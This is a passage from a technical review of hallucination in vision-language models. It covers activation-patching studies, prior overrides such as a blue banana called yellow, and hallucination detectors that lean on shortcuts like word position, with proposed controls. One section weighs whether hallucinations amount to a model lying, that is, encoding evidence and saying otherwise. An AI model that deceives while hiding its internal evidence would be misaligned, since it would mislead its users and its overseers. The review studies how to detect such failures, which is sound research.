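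The choice of labels matters too. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect which objects LLaVA "internally believes" are in a picture, but its labels are the objects LLaVA mentioned in its own descriptions. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict what the model will say, including its hallucinations, so it is unlikely to reveal when the model represents one thing and says another.

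## Intervention tests: whether the encoded evidence affects the answer

Two papers from 2026 used activation patching to test whether the visual evidence a model encodes affects its answer, and their main results look incompatible.

*Encoded but Disconnected* put POPE's adversarial questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and examined 200 wrong answers from each. The logit lens at the answer position showed at least one middle layer favouring the right answer in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. But copying in a hidden state at a single position corrected none of 50 answers for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen and at most one of 50 for InternVL3. The paper concludes that the encoded answer accompanies the output without causing it.

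In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. They tested nine models on 100 pictures each, copying hidden states from a run on the normal version (a yellow banana) into the run on the altered one. Replacing the hidden states at only the last position changed the answer to the normal colour in 0% to 1% of cases, while replacing them at every position changed it in 60% to 84%. They conclude that the visual evidence drives the answer, and that errors arise when the model weighs this evidence against expectation.

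### Why the position matters

Information about an object moves from the image tokens to the last position fairly late in the network, so patching the last position's activations in earlier layers can't change that information because it isn't there yet.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured when the transfer happens in eleven open models. Most of their results come from pictures made to defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the usual parrot. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the expected answer. Turning the picture grey lowers the margin. They then ran the model on the colour picture and replaced some hidden states with those from the grey copy. If this reproduced the drop, the replaced states had held the lost evidence.

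| Layer of LLaVA-1.5 (32 in all) | Drop reproduced at the image tokens | Drop reproduced at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92% | 2% |
| 16 | 79% | 14% |
| 20 | 45% | 44% |
| 21 | 31% | 59% |
| 24 | 18% | 72% |
| 27 | 7% | 88% |

In all eleven models, the answer position began to have a larger effect on the answer than the image tokens between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The only new finding here is the depth of this crossover, since it has to happen somewhere: the picture enters at the image tokens, and the model reads its answer from the last position.

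This accounts for the last-position result of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who patched LLaVA-1.5 at about layer 12, where nearly all the evidence is still in the image tokens. They describe last-position patching as failing in vision-language models, but it works once the evidence has reached that position. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using pairs of pictures such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Copying the last position's state from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run had little effect through the middle layers, but the shift in the margin more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, from 0.067 to 0.223 logits. Almost all of that increase came from the layer's attention step.

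The 60% to 84% flip rate mostly measures how often the model gives different answers to the two pictures. If a researcher replaces every position at some layer, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the yellow-banana run, so they compute the same answer. The flip rate would therefore be much the same at any layer.

Replacing only the image tokens changed 51% to 84% of the answers, while replacing only the text tokens changed 0% to 2%. So the colour was still mainly in the image tokens at that layer, and the answer depended on it there.

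All of these flips went from the visible colour to the expected one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the absence of reverse flips in 900 patched runs as evidence that the layer's influence runs in one direction. But every donor run used an ordinary picture, and we have no reason to expect the states for a yellow banana to make a model say "blue". The experiment explains what the model relied on when it answered correctly, but not the cases where it called the blue banana yellow.

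For those failures they rely on comparisons of hidden states. The distance between the states for the blue and yellow bananas was about as large when the model gave the wrong colour as when it gave the right one, with ratios of 0.81 to 1.20 across ten models. The encoder therefore probably didn't miss the change altogether, but the distance would also reflect changes that have nothing to do with naming a colour. They also report that the final gap between the two answers' logits predicts a model's success rate, while the distance does not. The result for the logit gap is nearly true by definition, because they count a success whenever the visible colour has the higher logit.

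### What the single-position null rules out

The depth of the patches cannot explain the null result in *Encoded but Disconnected*. They covered layers 12 to 24 of LLaVA, and by layer 21 the answer position should hold more of the evidence than the image tokens do.

The choice of donors explains the null result better. Each donor was a question that the model had answered correctly and whose true answer was the opposite of the receiving question's. For example, if the model wrongly says that there is a lamp, the donor must be a question to which it correctly answered "yes". The patch then copies a state that leads to "yes" into a run that would already end in "yes", but the experiment counts a success only if the answer becomes "no". A null result is therefore expected whether or not the middle-layer signal matters.

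The paper excluded the other donors because they might simply transfer their own answer to the receiving run. The concern is fair, but on yes/no questions the exclusion leaves only donors whose answer matches the erroneous one. Vankadaru and DuTell avoid the problem by using an edited copy of the same picture as the donor.

The choice of positions weakened the test further. One was the first token of the prompt, whose state carries no information about the image because it comes before the image and cannot draw on later tokens. Another was the last image token, one of 576 in LLaVA. The paper also reports 12,600 patched runs on single attention heads in Qwen (a head is one of several parallel units within a layer's attention), but the grid it describes would take 100,800 runs.

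Intervening on one head in InternVL3 did change answers, 13 of 50 in the main test and 16 of 50 in a repeat. These answers moved away from the donor's answer, so the head was not transmitting that answer. Random noise of the same size changed 7 of 50, and the difference from 16 is not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.056$). Some of these answers may have been so close to the threshold that a disturbance at the right place was enough to change them.

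Neither null result shows that a model ignores its visual evidence, because one patch came too early in the network and the other used donors that could not have corrected the error.

### Which errors carry the signal

The claim that a middle layer favours the right answer in 68% to 91% of errors covers both hallucinated objects, where the model wrongly answers "yes", and overlooked objects, where it wrongly answers "no". *Encoded but Disconnected* reports that the middle layer favours the right answer in 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers but in less than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers, so the finding applies mostly to overlooked objects.

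LLaVA fits this description almost perfectly. Of its 200 errors, 148 were wrong "no" answers, and all of these carried the signal. Only about one of the 52 wrong "yes" answers did. So nearly all of the 74% of LLaVA's errors that the paper classes as encoded but not expressed are cases where the model failed to report an object that was present.

A bias towards "yes" in the middle layers would produce the same numbers. If those layers favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, they will seem to encode the right answer whenever it is "yes" and never when it is "no". The 74.5% would then be little more than the share of LLaVA's errors that concern objects in the picture. The lamp experiment found such a bias in the same model, from about layer 13. Measuring how often the middle layers favour "yes" for absent objects that LLaVA correctly denies would test this directly.

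The results of the paper's repair for LLaVA point to the same conclusion. Adding layer 12's logit-lens reading to the final logits corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers with the signal, six of seven without it, and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. If layer 12 leans towards "yes", adding its reading simply lowers the criterion for answering "yes". For Qwen, the repair was a prompt ending "When in doubt, say yes", which corrected 31 of 158 wrong "no" answers and none of 42 wrong "yes" answers. The paper does not claim that either repair improves accuracy overall.

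The split by direction does not fit the other two models as well. Qwen's 91% is 182 errors, but only 158 of its errors were wrong noes, so at least 24 of its 42 wrong yeses must have carried the signal, far more than 5%. By the same arithmetic, at least 43% of InternVL3's wrong yeses carried it. In these models, then, a "no" appeared in the middle layers before some of the hallucinations.

That is weak evidence of a suppressed answer, because an error counts if even one layer favours the right word, and the window covers 12 layers in Qwen and 21 of the 28 in InternVL3. If each of 21 layers had an independent 10% chance of favouring the right word, 89% of errors would count by chance. Neighbouring layers are much alike, so the real chance rate is lower, but we can't tell how much lower without a control. The obvious control is to count how often some middle layer favours the wrong answer when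 the model's final answer is right.

### How expectation outweighs a picture

A prior override needs an expectation as well as evidence. Vankadaru and DuTell measured the expectation by removing the picture and recording how strongly the model preferred the expected answer. They kept only the items on which the expected answer won without the picture. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted

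$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{image wins}) = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture and $\pi$ is the strength of the expectation. Clarity is 1 for an untouched picture and falls as the blur or noise increases. The weights $a$ and $b$ were both reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In the eleventh, Gemma-3-12B, the weight on expectation was uncertain.

Blur and the strength of the model's expectation had mostly additive effects. In the seven fits with blur applied at a fixed input size, the strongest blur cut the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the expectation was weak or strong. This extends Barua and colleagues' additive rule to the model's own expectations.

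The fit explains only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error for outcomes with two possible values. Barua and colleagues' equation fitted their models' preferences far better, partly because they estimated how much each picture contributed to each answer, whereas $\tau$ records only how much the researchers degraded the picture. The same blur may hide a small ring but leave an eagle recognizable. The equation with $\tau$ gives the direction of two influences but does little to explain why a particular picture loses.

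The blur must still be present after the model's preprocessing. Three models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of a mild blur applied to the full-size version. Clarity seemed to have almost no weight in these models (−0.01 to 0.07) when the blur was applied before shrinking, but its weight was 0.31 to 0.33 when the blur was applied afterwards. Before concluding that a model is insensitive to degraded pictures, researchers should check that preprocessing did not remove the degradation.

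Most of the image's influence came from the surprising object. Blurring only the eagle lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while greying out an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested. Three commercial models from 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, showed a similar dependence. They gave the image's answer for 83% to 91% of pictures cropped to the object, compared with 30% to 51% for random crops of the same size.

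### A small push in the right direction

The ostrich pictures are an example of an override in which some of the evidence still affects the answer. With the standard wording, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only six of the edited ones. It kept its old answer for 131 of the 138 after the edit.

Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read a count from 1 to 9 at the answer position. In 49.8% of the errors where this model gave the expected number, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B version. One layer is again enough, but this test is stricter than a yes/no lens because there are nine options and the probe at that layer had to be more than 90% accurate on held-out pictures.

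The patching results show how little of this reached the output. Replacing the final state at the last layer reproduces the edited picture's output exactly, so the shift there is the whole effect of the edit. It averaged 0.301 logits, which multiplies the odds of the true count against the expected one by about 1.35. The extra leg moved the answer toward the true count, but not nearly enough to change it. Lan and colleagues found the same pattern looking only at outputs. When they removed objects from pictures, the preference for "yes" fell but did not reverse.

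Training can increase the encoded evidence's effect on the answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on such pairs, and the model's accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They did not retrain the vision encoder, which suggests that it already provided much of the necessary information. But the training data contained 30 slightly altered copies of each picture, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

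They also blurred pictures step by step and counted the answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers stayed the same throughout. These were 93.3% accurate, while accuracy over all questions had fallen to 56.8%. But the unchanged answers could still have depended on the original picture. For example, a model that answers "no" whenever a picture is unreadable would keep all its original "no" answers, and these would be as accurate as they were before the blurring.

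### Removing the image's influence and restoring it

Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that it is easier to remove the image's influence than to restore it. They identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer supported by the image and replaced their outputs with averages. In seven of eight architectures, this reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. In nine models, tripling the heads' deviation from their average reversed 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed expectation.

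Those figures do not show the asymmetry, since the restored shares are at least as large as the removed ones. Switching a head off and tripling it also differ in strength as interventions. Other results show the contrast more clearly. In three LLaVA models, deleting the 256 directions with the most variation at the image tokens reversed 34% to 42% of the answers that had followed the image. Sharpening the object in a clean picture did not raise the image's win rate in any of nine models, and cropping to the object lowered it in eight. Some of this is unsurprising, because researchers can always remove information but cannot add detail to an object that is already clear.

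The more serious problem for correcting overrides is that the repairs did not carry over to other tests. On a second set of conflicts, tripling the chosen heads beat tripling random ones in only five of nine models, and it lost more correct answers than the researchers had allowed for. On yes/no questions about natural photographs, the researchers pushed the hidden states along the direction of the answer the model gives without the picture. Accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points where the photograph contradicted that answer, fell by 3 to 12 where it agreed, and dropped slightly overall.

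Nooralahzadeh and colleagues obtained gains of 1.4 to 3.8 points on the colour task by steering early layers towards the average state for recoloured pictures. The largest gain was a net 11 answers out of 293. They measured the gains only on recoloured pictures, where a general push towards unusual colours would also help.

Vankadaru and DuTell specified 19 tests in advance. Two came out as predicted in every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and they could not complete three. One of the failed predictions was that sharpening the object would help. These results are a reason to trust some of their findings more than others. The transfer from image tokens to answer position appeared in every model, but the finding about the 256 directions held in only five of eleven further models outside the LLaVA family's design.

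They also repeated the patching on pictures that agreed with the model's expectation. In nine models, the evidence reached the answer position at the same depth as before or in the neighbouring group of layers. An override therefore doesn't seem to need a separate mechanism for suppressing the image. The evidence takes its normal route but arrives too weak to determine the answer.

### Damping the components behind a false yes

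*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* studies objects that the model reports but that are not in the image, rather than misdescribed ones like the blue bananas and three-legged ostriches. It again uses POPE's adversarial questions. The researchers added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce five models to guessing. They then restored one component at a time (the attention or the small network in one layer) to its value from the clean run, and measured how far the logits moved towards the right answer.

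Some components helped more on questions about absent objects that the model had answered correctly, and the paper calls these the grounding pathway. Components that had a larger effect when the model hallucinated make up the hallucination pathway. On hallucinated objects, restoring the grounding components pushed all five models towards the false "yes". The researchers infer that the language prior had redirected what these components encode.

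This reversal is partly built into the method. The clean run on a hallucinated object ends in "yes", so restoring parts of that run will tend to restore the "yes". The result does suggest that the picture contributed to the false answer, because the clean run is compared with one using noise. Part of the evidence for a hallucinated object may come from the rest of the picture. For example, a kitchen makes a kettle likely, but the model has to recognize the kitchen before that expectation can mislead it.

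The researchers then scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components to a quarter or a half of their original size. False yeses fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. Scaling down randomly chosen components slightly increased false yeses in the three models where they tried it, so the reduction depended on which components they scaled down.

If false yeses fall sharply but accuracy barely changes, the model must be missing more of the objects that are present. We can calculate how many more from the paper's accuracy figures, assuming that half the questions are about objects in the picture, as is standard in POPE.

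| Model | False yeses | Present objects reported | $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% | 2.1 → 2.3 | −0.1 → 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → 0.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.5% | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.5 | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 | 0.4 → 0.5 |

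Damping the components made all five models less ready to say yes but barely changed their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell present objects from absent ones. With about 400 questions per model, even the rise in Llama's sensitivity could be sampling error. The components therefore affect the answer mainly through the criterion for saying yes.

The paper also reports that the intervention reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. But the right answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so any shift towards "no" would count as an improvement.

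### What causal use would add to a charge of dishonesty

Suppose a better experiment showed that evidence that there is no lamp in the image reaches the answer position and makes "yes" less likely, but the model still answers "yes". The model would have used the evidence but given it too little weight. People with strong expectations make the same kind of mistake, which we call poor judgement.

If the encoded evidence affected neither the answer nor anything else the model did, there would be little reason to call it a belief. That would weaken the case for dishonesty, even though the gap between what a probe can read and what the model says is widest when the evidence has no effect on the answer.

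To show that the model is lying, we therefore need evidence that it uses the encoded information in its other responses. LLaVA's correct choices between a lamp and a dog suggest that it does, but do not establish it. An experimenter could look for an internal state that, when replaced, changes the forced choice, the caption and the model's stated confidence in a consistent way but leaves the yes/no answer the same. Such a state would be a much better candidate for a belief that there is no lamp.

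Even then, the false "yes" might come from a low criterion for saying "yes". To show that something was overriding the belief, the experimenter would have to find a component that turns the "no" into a "yes" for a reason unrelated to the picture, such as which answer the user seems to want. Switching that component off should raise $d'$ as well as make the model say "no" more often. Switching it off should also have less effect when the user has no apparent preference.

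The override experiments show no sign of such a component, and the fact that agreeing and conflicting pictures share a route is some evidence against one. But most of those experiments use objects that are plainly in view. Researchers can overwrite the image tokens for an eagle, but they cannot apply the same method directly to the 39 photographs in the lamp test, because a missing lamp has no image tokens.

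## Benchmark tests of hallucination detectors and the shortcuts they use

Benchmarks measure how often a hallucination detector gives false claims higher scores than true ones. A detector can do this well without showing that the model uses its visual evidence. A good result doesn't show whether the score responds to a conflict between the picture and the claim or to something else that tends to accompany errors.

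### From internal quantities to a score

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors that need no training and no extra pass through the model. Each scores an object's name $o$ at the position $t$ where it first appears in a caption, and higher scores mean stronger suspicion of hallucination. In the table, $p$ is the model's probability for the next word, $i$ runs over the image tokens, and $A_{t,j}^l$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $j$ in layer $l$, averaged over the heads. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way.

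| Detector | Score | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\log p(o)$ | The model gave the word a low probability |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ | Many other words were in contention |
| Internal Confidence (IC) | $1-\max_{l,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)_o$ | The logit lens finds the object's name at no image token |
| Contextual Lens (CL) | $1-\max_{l,i}\ \cos(h_i^l, h_t^l)$ | No image token resembles the word |
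| GLSim | $1-\big[w\,G+(1-w)\,L\big]$ | The word fits neither the scene nor any part of it |
| SVAR | $-\sum_l\sum_i A_{t,i}^l$ | The word drew little on the image |
| PAS | $\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{earlier caption}} A_{t,j}^l$ | The word drew heavily on the caption so far |

In GLSim, $G$ is the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of the last prompt token. $L$ is the average cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the image tokens where the logit lens ranks the object highest. Researchers tune the weight $w$ and the layers for each model.

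IC comes closest to testing for a mismatch, because it checks whether any part of the image supports the claim. It uses only the image tokens, so in most models the caption's wording can affect it only through the choice of which name to look up.

The two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, tend to make words look more suspect the later they come in a caption. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and every new word adds a position that shares them. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens, 24 other prompt tokens and the caption so far. At the 10th caption token, the image gets 94% of the attention and the earlier caption 1.5%. At the 100th, the image gets 82% and the earlier caption 14%. The later word would look more suspect on both scores, although this head's attention does not depend on what the picture or the text contains. Real heads do not spread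 their attention evenly, but a longer caption still pushes the scores in this direction.

### Equal attention to real and hallucinated objects

*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced SVAR on the premise that hallucinated words draw less on the image than the names of real objects do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) dispute this premise in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and measured attention at the positions of object names. Attention went mostly to text in layers 3 to 19 and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27. In those later layers, attention to the image was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. Their supplement extends the comparison to three more models.

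The most-attended patches differed in content between real and hallucinated objects. When the model wrote "suitcase", the logit lens decoded these patches as "suit" or "lug", as in "luggage". When it hallucinated a "cell phone", it attended to a blurry patch of ground that decoded to nothing like a phone. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, which decodes the most-attended image tokens with the logit lens and checks whether the results match the object's name or a synonym. IC accepts support from any patch, while this detector requires it from a patch the model attended to most when it wrote the word. The detector will also flag some real objects, since Neo and colleagues found that most positions covering a visible object don't yield its name.

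The researchers then hid the most-attended patches and regenerated the description. In about two thirds of the hallucinations, the false object disappeared. They attribute these cases to confusing regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape that the model took for a bowl. In the remaining third, the object stayed in the description and the model's attention moved to other patches, which decoded correctly as things in the picture. Their example is a microwave in a kitchen that has none. The bowl looks like a perceptual error and the microwave like a prior override. Hiding patches can also change the rest of the description, so the two-to-one ratio is approximate.

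SVAR's good benchmark results are compatible with equal attention for real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27, because in LLaVA-1.5 SVAR adds up attention from layers 5 to 18. It is still unclear why attention differs in those earlier layers, but one possible cause is the growing length of the caption.

The shape of the attention is no more informative than the amount. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested the common assumption that a model is more reliable when its attention is tightly focused. Across 3,090 questions, the number of attention clusters had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001). The models still needed the patches they attended to most, since hiding the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for LLaVA and 11 for PaliGemma.

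Probes on hidden states did much better in the same study, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.97 on POPE. The figures for a second benchmark of 90 open-ended questions match those for POPE to three decimals in all three models, so they are very unlikely to come from a separate measurement. On VQA v2, which contains everyday questions about photographs, the model's output confidence beat the probe in two of the three models (0.89 against 0.80 and 0.78).

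### Detectors that learn from labelled answers

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, trained probes to predict a hallucination before the model writes anything. They put 10,000 questions from six benchmarks to eight open models, and GPT-4 labelled each answer. The probe is a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that reads the hidden state at the last position $n$ of the question:

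$$s = \mathrm{MLP}(h_n^l)$$

The intuition is that the model's state when it starts to answer already indicates how risky the answer is. At the last layer, AUROC averaged 0.87 across the eight models and reached 0.93 for Gemma-3-12B.

*FaithSCAN* combines several signals on the assumption that different errors leave traces in different places. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, take the log-likelihood, entropy and hidden state of each answer token, along with features of the image. They compress each kind of signal $k$ into a vector $e_k$ and learn how much weight $\alpha_k$ to give it:

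$$s = \sigma\!\left(w^\top g\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k e_k\Big)+b\right)$$

Here $g$ is a learned adjustment and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 over three datasets with InstructBLIP and LLaVA. On HaloQuest, which contains many questions with false premises, a plain logistic regression did slightly better for both models. A larger vision-language model labelled the answers. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer was false or added details that the picture neither confirmed nor ruled out, so the detector learns to predict both kinds of error.

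Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, have the model state its evidence $E$ before it gives an answer $a$. They then replay the same text without the image $I$ and measure the information gain:

$$S_{\text{Conf}} = \log p(a\mid I,E)-\log p(a\mid E)$$

A large positive value means that the image made the answer more likely even after the model had put its evidence into words. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning because they hold that a rational answer should follow from the stated evidence alone. In their leading example, Idefics2 wrote that the picture showed a parked motorcycle and then correctly concluded that there was none. The high score may therefore mean that the model used the image to reach the right answer despite its own false description, and there is little reason to discourage that kind of influence.

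A negative value would be closer to a mismatch signal, since it means the image made the answer less likely and the model still gave it. But the detector discards the sign. It combines $S_{\text{Conf}}$ with two entropy scores, one for the final yes or no and one for the choice between assertive and hedging words in the evidence. It then fits a probability distribution to these three numbers for correct answers and scores a new answer by how improbable its numbers are, so unusually high and low values both count as suspicious.

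On POPE's adversarial questions, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.86 over four models, compared with 0.79 for a supervised probe and 0.71 for a method that samples ten answers. It did best on Idefics2 (0.95) and worst on Qwen2-VL (0.78) and DeepSeek-VL2 (0.80), whose hallucinations often had the same profile as their correct answers. We would expect a sincere mistake to look like normal processing on every measure, so this result is, if anything, evidence against Xiong and colleagues' description of these errors as "confident lies".

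### The position of a word as a detector

Chen and colleagues compared the seven training-free detectors with a rule that scores an object only by how late its name appears in the caption, ignoring the image and the caption's meaning. Six open models wrote detailed captions for 5,000 COCO photographs, and the researchers used CHAIR to identify the hallucinated objects.

The table also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what fraction of flagged objects are hallucinated across thresholds. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate.

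| Detector | AUROC, six models | AUPRC, six models | AUPRC, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.228 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.703 | 0.410 | 0.447 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 | 0.451 |
| CL | 0.732 | 0.434 | 0.536 |
| IC | 0.762 | 0.481 | 0.504 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 | 0.544 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 | 0.514 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.493 |
| Word position | 0.797 | 0.455 | 0.509 |
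| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 | 0.563 |

By AUROC, word position beats five of the seven detectors and comes within two hundredths of the best. In both LLaVA models, position divided by caption length had the highest AUROC of all. (A live system could not use this version, because it needs to know how long the caption will be.)

The likely reason is that models describe large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later. They may also infer later objects from the ones they already named.

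Results for individual models differed from the averages. For Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR reached an AUPRC of 0.505, compared with 0.372 for position, and for Gemma 4 E4B, GLSim reached 0.405, compared with 0.272. Position was also less predictive on Objects365, a second collection of photographs, where its AUROC averaged 0.660 and GLSim's averaged 0.714. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, however, position's AUROC was within 0.02 of the best detector's. Some detectors clearly measure more than position in some models, but a high score alone is not enough to identify them.

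### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

Late words in a caption are more often wrong, so any good detector will tend to give them higher scores, even if it doesn't use position. To test whether detectors depend on position itself, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and changed what came before them.

In one version they removed all the earlier sentences and recalculated the detector's score. The object's name now came early, but the model had also lost whatever those sentences said. In another version they replaced each earlier sentence with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The content was gone, but the name stayed roughly where it had been. If $\Delta$ is the change in a detector's score, the share due to position is

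$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}-\Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}$$

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, this share was about 20% for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. IC did not change, as expected, because it uses only the image tokens. Negative log-likelihood moved in the opposite direction. Without the earlier sentences, the model assigned the object's name a lower probability, which made the object more suspect by this score.

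The bland filler sentences may themselves affect what the model attends to. The percentages measure the average fall in the score after a deliberate change to the text, so the 98% for PAS is not the share of its accuracy that comes from position. Position had a weaker direct effect in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, although SVAR and PAS still depended on it more than the other detectors did.

### Replacing the image with a grey one

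Chen and colleagues also adapted the blank-image test to detectors. They kept each caption and its labels but gave the model a plain grey image and recalculated the scores. A detector that compares the caption with the picture should fail, because the grey image has no content to compare with the caption.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, negative log-likelihood, entropy and IC fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim fell to slightly above chance. The two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, hardly changed, so they could rank the objects in a caption almost as well without the photograph as with it. They also hardly changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but both lost accuracy in Qwen3-VL, as did SVAR in Gemma 4 and PAS in InternVL2. Whether a score depends on the picture therefore varies by model, so researchers have to test each combination of score and model.

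Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. They classed a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the false object at the same point in the caption, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed. On the language-based cases in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use the model's internals beat likelihood and entropy by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the image-sensitive cases, these detectors had no consistent advantage, and some did worse by up to 0.11.

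Part of this contrast comes from how the cases were sorted. A word that the model would choose even without a picture tends to have a high probability, so likelihood and entropy will usually miss it when it is false. The image-sensitive cases matter more for a mismatch detector because the picture affected the false claim, but reading the model's internals helped little with them.

### Describing the small objects first

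If SVAR and PAS rely on the usual order of description, changing that order should make them fail. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the picture first and the prominent ones later. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only objects that a model had named under both prompts.

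When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for details that a sighted person would overlook, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Word position did no better than likelihood and entropy, while IC, CL and GLSim moved ahead. The same prompt hurt detection less in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The request is realistic, since a blind user might well make it. An instruction to start with the most obvious objects barely changed the results, so varying the prompt is a useful check only if it changes the order in which the model mentions objects.

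### What the detectors add to one another

The weaker detectors still add information beyond word position. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word position and then added the detectors in groups. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are below.

| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + CL and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + IC | 0.66 |
| + Negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

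SVAR and PAS do well on their own but add almost nothing to a regression that already includes position. Likelihood and entropy do worst on their own, yet including them with everything else adds 0.05. A developer who ranked the detectors individually would therefore have kept the wrong ones. The gain over position is a little smaller if we divide position by caption length (0.71 compared with 0.56).

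The pattern did not hold in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, where SVAR and PAS improved on position. In Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, the two newer models, almost all of the gain came from adding CL and GLSim.

In another of their experiments, one model wrote the captions, and a different model read them with the picture and supplied the internal quantities for the scores. The performance of CL and GLSim seemed to depend more on the model that read the captions than on the one that wrote them, though Chen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. If a score works when it comes from another model, it measures how well the caption fits the picture for any model that reads it, and need not reflect any information the writing model had when it made the false claim.

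### What a fair test has to include

The evidence so far calls for at least four controls on any detector that claims to find a mismatch between image and claim.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | Scores each object by its place in the caption | A detector that mainly tracks how far the caption has run |
| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the words, without the image or hidden states | Clues in the wording, and objects that models often get wrong |
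| Blank image | Recalculates the scores with the same text and a grey image | A detector that does not use the picture |
| Changed order | Has the model describe small objects first | A detector that needs the usual order of description |

A detector can be useful even if it predicts hallucinations less accurately than position does, provided it adds information that position lacks. The best comparison therefore puts both into one model, as in the logistic regression, and checks whether adding the detector improves the predictions. Detectors should be compared with a text-only baseline in the same way. Chen and colleagues did not include a trained text-only baseline, but Nguyen and colleagues found that word counts alone could identify many of the false premises about films. A caption's text offers similar clues, since a fork mentioned after a plate and a knife is more likely to be hallucinated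 than an elephant mentioned in the first sentence.

For yes/no questions, the answer itself is as simple a shortcut as position is in captions, because only a yes can be an object hallucination. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, a rule that flags every yes would catch all 150 false ones and wrongly flag 450 of the other 850 answers, for an AUROC of 0.74. This is another reason to score a detector for these questions on the yes answers alone.

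Passing all four controls would show that a score depends on the picture as well as the text, but not that it detects a conflict between them. Likelihood and entropy, for example, pass the blank-image test even though they measure only how unsure the model was of its next word.

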